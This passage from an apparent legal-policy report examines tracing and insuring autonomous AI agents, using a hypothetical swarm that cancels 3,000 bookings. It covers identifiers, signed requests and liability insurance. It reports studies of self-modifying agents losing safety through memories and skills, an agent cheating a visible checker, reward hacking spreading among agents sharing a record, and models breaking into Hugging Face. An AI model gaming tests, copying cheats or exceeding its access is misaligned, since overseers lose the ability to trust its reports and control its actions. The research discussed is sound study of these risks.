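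The best reason to require traceability and insurance first is timing. A court can decide years later whether an operator was careless, but it cannot recover a log that nobody kept, and nobody can buy insurance for a loss that has already happened. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that policymakers should require the means of tracing agents before "the inevitable harms force courts to improvise". Deterrence also needs both measures, because someone who expects never to be found, or who has nothing to lose, has little reason to be careful under any standard of liability.

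Neither traceability nor insurance replaces a liability rule. Liability insurance pays only what the operator legally owes, so if the law gives the booking service no claim for a purely financial loss, the insurer owes it nothing either.

### Following an action back to a person

Suppose the booking service does not know who cancelled the 3,000 bookings. Its logs should contain the time of each request, the account used (if the agent logged in) and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Public registers show which company controls that address, usually a cloud host or a home internet provider. That company can match the address and time to a customer, though it will rarely give out the name without a court order.

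The next step in the trace is the customer's computer, where the framework's logs may show which of the 40 agents sent the request, what instructions it had and which API key it was using. The model provider can match the key to an account, and the account to a name and a payment card.

The booking service never receives the API key. The framework uses the key on one connection, to get text from the model provider, and contacts the booking service on another. So the service cannot tell whose model was involved, or whether there was a model at all. Often only the operator's computer has records of both connections. If those records are gone, the service would have to persuade each provider to search its stored prompts for the service's name, and providers keep prompts for a limited time.

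| Link in the trail | Who has the record | How the trail can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the website | The website | The agent used no account, or a false name |
| IP address | Cloud host or internet provider | The operator hid the address, or the host deleted its records |
| Agent and instructions | The operator | The operator kept no logs, or the agents overwrote them |
| API key | The operator and the model provider | Somebody stole the key, or the agent used a local model and needed none |
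| Person | The model provider and the card company | The customer gave a false name and paid with a prepaid card |

Even complete records can point to the wrong person. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an API key does not prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it. People often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If a thief copied one from a hobbyist's public code, the provider's records would point to the hobbyist.

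Many operators also let an agent log in with the operator's own passwords. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the agent's actions then become "indistinguishable" from the person's in every audit log. This is a serious problem for an employer investigating a leak. It matters less to the booking service, which would usually sue the account holder whether that person or their agent cancelled the bookings. But whether the person or the agent acted could decide a claim under hacking law, which depends on what the person intended.

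### Identifiers and signed requests

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several co-authors propose giving each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, just as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a related paper by Chan and co-authors, describes identifiers that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer, with further details on an attached "agent card".

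In the booking case, each of the 40 agents would have its own identifier, and the card could give an address for urgent complaints. This might also narrow the control gap, because a host or provider that received a complaint could stop the agent that was cancelling bookings without shutting down the whole company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the process numbers that let an operating system stop one program and leave the rest running.

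An identifier alone is text that another agent could copy. To guard against this, the operator's software can sign each request with a secret key. The website checks the signature against the matching public key, so a copied identifier fails without the secret key. NIST describes a similar protection for access tokens, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a stolen token useless unless the thief also has the key.

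A signature still proves only that some software had the key. Someone must check who the operator is before issuing the key, and the operator has to store it where the agents cannot read it. Otherwise, an agent with permission to open every file on the machine could pass the key to another agent.

It is also unclear why a hobbyist would give an agent an identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that businesses could refuse to deal with agents that have none, but notes that this is harder for businesses that also serve people. A booking site cannot turn away every visitor without a signature, because most of them are human. It could let signed agents use a faster channel and limit how many bookings anyone else can cancel in an hour. That limit would have helped in the booking case even if no agent had an identifier.

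The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, said in November 2025 that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale. Companies and standards bodies have since been working on ways to prove who authorised an agent. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, names three of them: GLEIF, which runs a global system of company identifiers; the FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords; and iProov, an identity-checking firm. NIST wrote in August that FIDO's work on tying an agent's credentials to its user was still in its early phases.

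### Handover logs and identity checks

When agents pass work to one another, an identifier on the last request is little help in tracing where the instruction came from. Srinivasan would require a log entry at every handover, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Much of the technology for this already exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol set out how agents communicate with tools and with each other. Srinivasan points out that no law requires anyone to use them for this purpose.

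The proposal is meant for agents from different companies that choose one another as they work. A small swarm needs a slightly different log, because the 40 booking agents can influence one another through their shared instruction file without handing anything over. The log would have to include every change to that file and be stored where the agents cannot alter it. This would make it easier to prove which agent or edit caused a loss, but it would not identify an operator who keeps the log and refuses to come forward.

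Identity checks on API customers address that problem. Banks verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and a model provider could do the same before issuing an API key. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before giving them API access to some of its most advanced models. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable identity checks, though this doesn't mean it checks every customer. If an operator buys access through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller.

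All three incidents of 2026 involved rented models, so providers could have checked every operator's identity. Those checks would have made a difference in only one incident, because the operators in the other two, Andrew and PocketOS, came forward by themselves. In the third, Shambaugh needed both an identifier on the agent's account or posts, to know where to send a subpoena, and an identity check, so that the response would identify the operator.

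### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agent identity among its research priorities. That same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) outlined a possible project to show how existing login and access standards could apply to agents. The project would cover ways to tell agents from people, link each agent to the user who gave it authority, and keep a tamper-proof record of its actions.

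The project is for businesses that want to control their own agents. Booth and colleagues write that the first effort will not address "external agents from untrusted sources", which is what a stranger's swarm is to a booking site. They leave agents run by individuals for a possible later stage. These are harder, according to NIST's August post, because a business has little control over how a consumer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell it from a person, especially if the consumer has shared a password. The post concludes that the secure method will also have to be easy to use.

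The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the demonstration as planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), invites comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for AI.) So NIST has produced useful advice for companies, but nothing yet that would let a website identify who runs a hobbyist's agent.

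The US government has the same problem with its own agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In October, the federal bodies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. These include keeping evidence and contacting affected parties, as a victim would want an operator to do. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

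### Why a company with $30,000 takes too little care

Finding the operator helps only if the operator can pay. In the booking case, the $2,000 approval step cuts the chance of a $400,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%, which prevents $3,600 of expected loss a year. It saves the company only $270 of that, because the company has $30,000 and cannot lose more. The company would need about $222,000 in the bank for the step to pay for itself. If victims could identify the operator only half the time, the saving would fall to $135 and the company would need about $444,000.

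These figures assume that the company is liable whenever its agents cause the loss. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would not be liable for the remaining 0.1% either. The step would then save it 1% of $30,000, or $300, which is not enough of an increase to change the conclusion.

The booking service recovers at most $30,000 of its $400,000 loss, or 7.5%, before legal fees. If suing would cost $50,000, the booking service would do better not to sue. A company that foresees this has even less reason to be careful.

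The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and have too little reason to buy liability insurance. Before the insurer's costs and profit, cover for the full $400,000 would cost the company 1% of that sum, or $4,000 a year. The cover would protect $30,000 that the company has a 1% chance of losing, which is worth about $300. Few companies would buy this cover unless the law or a customer required it.

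Compulsory insurance could change the company's decision about the approval step. The step would cost $2,000 a year but cut the premium for the same cover from $4,000 to $400, so the company would adopt it out of self-interest. Together, the step and the insurance would cost $2,400 a year, about 13% of the company's API bill, and the booking service could collect everything the company owed.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company uses the approval step. If every customer pays the same premium, the company will skip that step, and once insured it no longer has even its own $30,000 at risk. Victims get paid, but there are just as many accidents. Self-modification makes checking harder, because the instructions an insurer reads in January may be gone by March. An approval step may also provide no real check. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too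 many requests from an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. An insurer would therefore want to see how often the approver refuses requests.

### What insurers cover now

For years, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for some AI losses because nothing excluded them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering twenty years ago, before they excluded such losses and sold separate cyber policies.

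In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can produce text, images or code, so it covers the models behind OpenClaw. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a business's products and completed work.

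Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain one. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI in September, which leaves a startup unsure whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

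These exclusions could leave a startup without cover if its agent published something like the attack on Shambaugh. They matter less for the cancelled bookings, because general liability policies do not normally cover a stranger's purely financial loss. For that kind of loss, the company would have to seek cover under cyber insurance or professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a business's services.

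Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Many of these policies require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do damage with access that somebody deliberately gave it, and there may be no attacker or unauthorised login. The deletion at PocketOS was close to this, since the agent used a working token.

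Some insurers may also pay less when AI is involved. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that draft terms from Beazley and QBE would limit payouts for certain AI losses to about 10% of a policy's value. Under such terms, a $1 million policy would pay about $100,000 towards the booking service's loss. Beazley replied that it was still developing the wording and had not used it in any active policy, and QBE denied that it was retreating from AI risks.

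In professional liability insurance, the amount the insurer pays can depend on how it counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, note that it may be unclear whether repeated errors by one AI tool are a single claim or many. Suppose the company's policy requires it to pay the first $1,000 of each claim. The insurer then pays $399,000 if the 3,000 cancellations are one claim, but nothing if each is a separate claim for $133.

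Specialist insurers have started to sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty among the sellers, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The lowest limit is five times the booking service's loss, and a company that spends $18,000 on its API can afford a few hundred dollars, but the cheapest policy may not cover 40 unattended agents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies.

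HSB, part of Munich Re, designed its AI policy for small and medium-sized businesses. The policy lists cover for physical injury, property damage and advertising injury, so it would help with a defamatory blog post but probably not with the cancelled bookings. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, HSB adds the cover to other insurers' business policies instead of selling it directly, so a hobbyist without a business policy could not get it.

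Insurers also differ in how closely they examine the agents. Testudo, a startup that took part in a programme at Lloyd's of London, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its use of AI and its model provider. Those facts would not show whether the company has an approval step. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC combines insurance with a written standard and tests in which auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously. AIUC charges less for safer systems. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a live policy backed by AIUC's standard.

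The startup Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Continuous monitoring suits self-modifying agents much better than a yearly questionnaire because it can catch changes made after the policy starts. It would also give the insurer a detailed view of its customers' business.

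### Cars, drones and who would check

Most countries require drivers to have insurance for harm they cause to others. The requirement is enforceable because a car's number plate leads to its registered keeper and the police can check whether the car is insured. Britain also has a fund, paid for by insurers, that compensates victims of uninsured or untraced drivers.

The system still has large gaps. The insurance industry estimates that about one American driver in seven has no insurance. Required cover can also be low. California requires only $15,000 for damage to other people's property, half of what the company in the booking case already has in the bank.

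If insurance were required, someone would have to check that hobbyists had it. The model provider is the most practical choice, because the operator already has an account with it and it could ask for a policy number before issuing an API key. But it sells the same access to people who never run agents, so it would have to rely on customers to describe their use honestly. A website could ask for proof of insurance along with a signed identifier, if it could tell that its visitor was an agent. A cloud host could also check, but it would miss agents running on home computers.

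The provider could instead buy one policy for all its customers and add the cost to the price of the API. Nobody would have to check each hobbyist, and beginners would be covered by default. But careful and careless customers would pay the same rate unless the provider monitored them. The arrangement would also come close to making the provider strictly liable up to the policy's limit.

Drones may be a better model than cars for people who run agents as a hobby. In the United States, recreational pilots register with the aviation authority for $5 every three years, and drones under 250 grams are exempt if flown only for fun. Most registered drones must also broadcast an identifier that bystanders can read but only the authorities can match to the owner. Federal law does not require recreational pilots to carry insurance, so it makes them traceable without ensuring that they can pay for damage.

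### Anonymous speech

An identity requirement would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident might use an agent to publish criticism of a government, and an employee might use one to report a crime. American law has long protected anonymous speech of this kind. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had been fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

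An agent can be traceable without its operator's name being public. It could carry a number, as a drone does, and the organisation that issued the number could keep the name private unless a court ordered its release. American courts already have a procedure for deciding such requests. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court required a company to notify anonymous critics and present evidence for its claim before it could learn who they were. Shambaugh could probably have met that test, since he had the post and could show that some of it was false.

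This is a good answer where courts are independent and the issuer keeps its records safe, but it is much less reassuring to a dissident whose government can demand the name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

Chan thinks identifiers are most justified where a system could have a large impact, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. A narrower law could require them for agents that change other people's records and exempt those that only publish. That would protect the dissident and cover the cancelled bookings. But it would also exempt MJ Rathbun's blog, so the victim who most needed to identify an operator in 2026 still could not.

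### Operators who avoid the checks

Someone who wants to hide can download a model and run it on their own computer, with no API key, no identity check and no provider to ask for an insurance certificate. Providers' checks might therefore burden honest customers while the worst operators avoid them.

The objection that users can evade checks is stronger for malicious users than for careless ones. None of the three incidents of 2026 appears to have involved someone who planned harm and prepared to escape the consequences. Careless users tend to choose whatever is easiest to set up, and a good local model needs expensive hardware. Providers' checks would still miss some careless users, and could miss a larger share as downloadable models improve.

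A signed identifier does not depend on who runs the model, so a website could demand one from agents with local models too, though those agents could still pose as people. A fund like Britain's, paid for by a small charge on API use or on insurance premiums, could compensate victims when every check fails. But customers who obey the rules would then pay for those who avoid them.

### The cost to beginners

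A hobbyist who spends $240 a year on a model API might have to pay $300 for insurance, which would more than double the cost of the hobby. Many people learn to build software by experimenting, and some of them give the results away. An insurance requirement could limit agents to companies that can afford to comply.

Legislators could reduce this burden by copying the exemption for light drones. An agent that only reads web pages, or works in a sandbox on its owner's files, poses little risk to strangers and would need neither an identifier nor insurance. The duty would begin when an operator lets an agent change other people's records, spend money or contact strangers without approval. Since a self-modifying agent may give itself new tools, the exemption should depend on limits that the agent cannot change, which would also give beginners a reason to set them.

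Some hobbyists would still have to pay for insurance or stop running their agents. If an agent is expected to cause $300 of harm to strangers each year and its owner would not pay $300 to run it, the premium works as intended by leading the owner to stop. But if the insurer charges $300 for a harmless agent only because it cannot tell it from a dangerous one, the hobbyist has to pay or stop without making anyone safer.

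### Pricing without loss records

Insurers set premiums from past claims, and for agents they have very few. James Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says the risk is hard to price because an agent's audit trail is thin and its behaviour is not repeatable. The yearly chance of a loss in the booking case could be 0.5% or 1%, so the fair premium for $400,000 of cover could be $2,000 or $4,000. An insurer that cannot tell which is right will charge the higher amount, add a margin, or refuse cover.

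Cyber insurers also began with little data and learned from the claims they paid. Compulsory cover would speed up this learning, especially if insurers had to share anonymised records of what went wrong. Traceability would help too, because insurers learn little from a loss that nobody has connected to an agent.

Losses that happen together are harder to insure. A fault in a popular model could affect every company that rents it, whereas one driver's mistake doesn't cause a thousand other crashes. Lyons likewise warns that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $4,000 a year for $400,000 of cover. The insurer collects $4 million a year. If one faulty update caused the maximum loss at every company, it would owe $400 million, or a hundred years of premiums. More data would help the insurer estimate that risk but would not provide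 the money to cover it.

Insurers protect themselves against such events with low limits, exclusions and reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a legislature made cover compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, insurers would in effect decide who could run agents. The legislature could start by requiring a limit much lower than the largest possible loss. A compulsory $100,000 policy would pay only a quarter of the booking service's claim, but that is more than three times what the company has in the bank.

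## Whether self-modification and swarms break the proof of fault

An insurer can charge more when it cannot predict what an agent will do, but the booking service, in a negligence claim, has to prove that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm and that the company's carelessness caused it. Self-modification makes foresight harder to prove, because the agents that cancelled the bookings may have behaved quite differently from the ones the founders set up. It is also harder to prove what caused the harm when the agents work in a swarm, since several of them may have contributed.

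If agents drift in ways that no careful person would expect, many victims will be unable to prove negligence, and strict liability becomes much more attractive. But if drift is a known risk, letting agents rewrite themselves unmonitored is itself careless, and existing law is adequate. Experiments published since 2025 mostly suggest that drift is a known risk, although they are less clear about how often it would harm a stranger.

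### Safety before and after self-modification

People who build self-modifying agents have warned about them for years. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that can read and rewrite its own code. The paper warns that this may lead to unpredictable behaviour, and recommends a sandbox and clear limits on what the agent may change. The coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) rewrite themselves inside isolated containers with no network access. The paper warns that if such agents could reach live systems, unintended changes might "spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse". Many OpenClaw agents already have access to live systems.

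Three research groups have since measured safety before and after an agent changed itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-modification with unintended and harmful results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined only memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked saved skills across tasks in four agents, including OpenClaw.

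| What the agent changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding tasks (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The same memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Order of work on coding tasks (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| The same order of work | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |
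| GPT-4o's memory of harmless web tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory of the same kind | Harmful web requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Saved skills, average over 21 set-ups (Mao and colleagues) | Harm done during harmless requests | Near 0% | 13.1% |

None of these changes altered the model's weights, so an ordinary API customer's agents could make all of them. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had retrained themselves. Every one became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two they tracked over 200 training steps.

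An agent's memory can also make it unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety held steady for dozens of rounds and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. An operator who checked the agent after 50 rounds would have had no warning.

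The change in the order of work would also have been hard to spot because it looked harmless. A program had tried different ways of organising the agent's coding and settled on making three attempts and picking the best. When the request was for malicious code, the attempt picked tended to be the most detailed one, which was also the most dangerous.

Agents also wrote unsafe tools. Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first could cause a security problem in the second. Averaged across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. There is no figure from before self-modification to compare this with, so the result shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but not that self-modification made them worse.

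### Harmless work and harmful requests

When Zhao and colleagues let agents learn only from harmless tasks, all seven models they tested carried out more harmful requests. They attribute this to the agents' memories, which contained mostly advice on how to get things done and very little on when to stop. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, almost the same as before it had any memories. Adding memories of refusals made agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

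Mao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave an agent alternating malicious and harmless tasks, let it save skills as it worked, then wiped everything except the skills and gave it three new harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to a team address and wants it saved as the standard method. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that sends the settings to an outside address. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

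The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues tested agents with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Agents that learned from harmless work became more willing to obey a bad instruction, but rarely did harm without one. In the booking case, nobody asked the agents to do anything malicious, so the 1.5% figure is the most relevant. The researchers built the tasks around known weaknesses, so that figure is not an accident rate. They also used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and tested OpenClaw with skill-writing methods developed elsewhere instead of its own.

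A hobbyist's agents may not stay in the harmless category for long, though, because an agent that reads email and public web pages takes in text from strangers. Even a small amount of malicious material can greatly increase harm. In two of the set-ups, three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16% to 35%, while six more raised it only to 41%.

### Drift as a known risk

Krook describes the argument that neither the developer nor the user can be responsible for an agent that neither could predict. The experiments support this for particular actions, since nobody could have predicted that the customer-service agent would go wrong at round 60. But for negligence, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and by the end of 2025 anyone who looked could have learned that agents become less safe as they accumulate memories and tools. Even a hobbyist who had never read a research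 paper could have seen in OpenClaw's personality file that the agent is allowed to change that file.

Reasonable precautions were also available, so an operator who took none of them would have trouble arguing that nothing could be done. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, which reduced the share of harmful coding requests carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%. In tests on OpenClaw by Mao and colleagues, an existing security plugin called SecureClaw cut harm during harmless requests from 21.3% to 4.7%, and the agents completed slightly more of their ordinary work. Mao and colleagues' own method, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it, reduced harm to 4.0%, but the agents completed 41% of the new tasks instead of 53%.

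Automatic tests are a weaker precaution when the agent can see them. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and was given the task of no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored highly on the researchers' check without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agent could read the checking code. A company that keeps its tests in a folder its agents can open should expect similar cheating.

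Cleaning up after a failure is even harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether removing a harmful memory or skill also removes whatever the agent later built from it. If the company's agents had wrongly cancelled a few bookings in March and the founders had deleted the faulty tool and restarted, a second failure in April would be easy to foresee.

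Proof of foresight does not settle causation. If the booking service's only complaint is that the company let its agents modify themselves, it has to show that they would probably not have caused the loss otherwise. Without other evidence, that means self-modification must have at least doubled the risk. The laboratory figures give very different answers:

- GPT-4o with memories: (50 − 37) / 50 = 26% of the harmful actions were due to the memories
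- The coding agent with memories: (20.6 − 0.6) / 20.6 = 97%

A claimant would lose using the GPT-4o figures but win using the coding agent's. The booking service can avoid this problem by pointing instead to the failure to set a limit of ten cancellations. That limit would have stopped the agents whether or not they had rewritten themselves, so self-modification matters less to this claim than it first appears.

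### How cheating spreads through a swarm

All of these experiments tested one agent or one system at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied what agents learn from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in a project repository before running it.

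Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could therefore act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the teams' instructions,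 4 of 68 agents cheated.

The cheating then spread through the record. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

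For the largest test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours, without any "accepted" labels. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. By comparison, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the rest did. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents held cheating on the first problem to 12%. In the smaller teams, a warning worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if it came afterwards.

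This weakens a small operator's potential defence that it tested an agent before using it. A company that tried one of its 40 agents alone would have seen little cheating and learned almost nothing about how the agents would behave with a shared file. The company also chose what to put in that file. A busy founder might naturally tell agents that any work that passes an automatic check counts as finished, and in this study that was enough to start the cheating.

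Vaid published in November 2026, however, so an operator whose swarm caused harm that August could not have known these results. All the tasks were programming problems, most experiments began with a planted cheat, and a single OpenAI model accounted for four fifths of the agents. Code written to fool a test mainly hurts whoever asked for it. The study is good evidence that agents which share their work will pick up one another's rule-breaking, but weaker evidence that they will break rules at a stranger's expense.

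Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A claimant suing the provider of a model that copied the cheat could use this result to show that a safer design was possible. But Vaid notes that another research group, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So it would be unwise to conclude from this evidence that either company's models are generally safer.

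### Agents that choose other agents

Srinivasan argued in June 2026 that the law of AI liability assumes a single agent, with one developer and one person directing it. Companies now build systems in which a coordinating agent divides up a request and passes the parts to specialist agents from other companies, choosing them as it goes. No person selects the combination, and the business that made the request may not know which agents worked on it.

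She thinks this causes trouble for several legal rules. The component-parts rule assumes somebody decided which parts to use. An employer's responsibility for its staff assumes somebody authorised the work, and the chain of authority breaks when agents hire one another across companies. Courts could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but would need to know what each company's agent contributed. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim faces what she calls a "near-impossible task".

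Srinivasan also objects that California's AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted on its own. This seems a smaller problem, because the statute denies that defence to all of them, though it does not divide the loss among them. She suggests legislators could make each company liable for the whole loss, make each pay in proportion to its fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

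### Forty agents with one owner

This difficulty is much smaller with the 40 booking agents. Suppose agent 7 wrote a tool that frees a slot by cancelling the existing booking, and added a line to the shared instruction file recommending the tool. Agent 23 read the line and used the tool 3,000 times.

The booking service can sue the company without knowing any of this. It has to prove that the company was careless, and the company ran both agents, connected them through one file and set no limit on cancellations. The service would gain nothing by proving that agent 7 did wrong and agent 23 did not, because an agent is not a legal person. It can treat the swarm as a single machine if it can trace the requests to the company.

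The details matter in other disputes. If agent 7 used one provider's model and agent 23 another's, a claim against a provider depends on which agent did what. The company might also argue that an outsider planted the tool. If one of the founders saw the tool and left it running, the booking service could argue that the company knew what its agents were doing, which would help the service's claim under hacking law. Settling these points would require the following records.

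| What someone has to prove | Record needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 wrote the tool | Every version of the tool, with the time and the agent that saved it | The company |
| Why it wrote the tool | The full prompt, including the shared file as it then stood, and the model's reply | The company, and the provider for a limited time |
| The tool reached agent 23 | Changes to the shared file, and a log of what each agent read | The company |
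| Agent 23 used it | Each use of a tool, with the exact version, matched to the cancellation times | The company and the booking service |
| A person saw the change | Approvals, notices opened, and logins to the page that shows changes | The company |
| The tool came from inside | A log of files and skills brought in from elsewhere | The company |

Mao and colleagues kept a similar set of records in their experiments. They saved every version of the skill library, every edit, and a list of the skills the agent retrieved for each task. With these they could establish whether an agent had written a harmful skill, retrieved it and acted on it. Keeping such records doesn't require a laboratory, but OpenClaw's default logs would be enough only for a short time. If each agent changed its skills 20 times a day, a log of 500 entries would go back 25 days. If the agents revised a tool daily, the tenth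 revision after the harmful one would erase it ten days later, which could easily be before a lawyer sent a first letter.

The company should also store the records where its agents cannot edit them. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues more generally that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. He also gives an example of what good records make possible. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over several days. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a small booking service might be able to reconstruct only a list of cancellations. Its own logs could never show what agent 7 had read beforehand.

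It is hardest to prove that a person saw the change, because a record that a notice appeared on a screen does not show that anyone read it. The booking service probably doesn't need this proof, since a negligence claim rarely depends on it. It was careless if a founder saw the tool and did nothing, and probably also careless if nobody looked at the agents' changes for weeks.

Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps by rerunning an AI with different prompts to find out what produced a result. With a self-modifying agent, this works only if someone kept its instructions, memories and tools as they were when it produced the result, and the provider still offers the same model. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early what evidence exists, including audit logs and testing documents,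 and whether they can preserve it.

### Several owners

Now suppose three companies own the agents. The first company's agent wrote the tool and shared it publicly. The second company's agent removed a confirmation step. The third company's agent found the altered version and cancelled the 3,000 bookings. The booking service can trace the requests to the third company, but the records of who wrote and altered the tool are on other people's computers.

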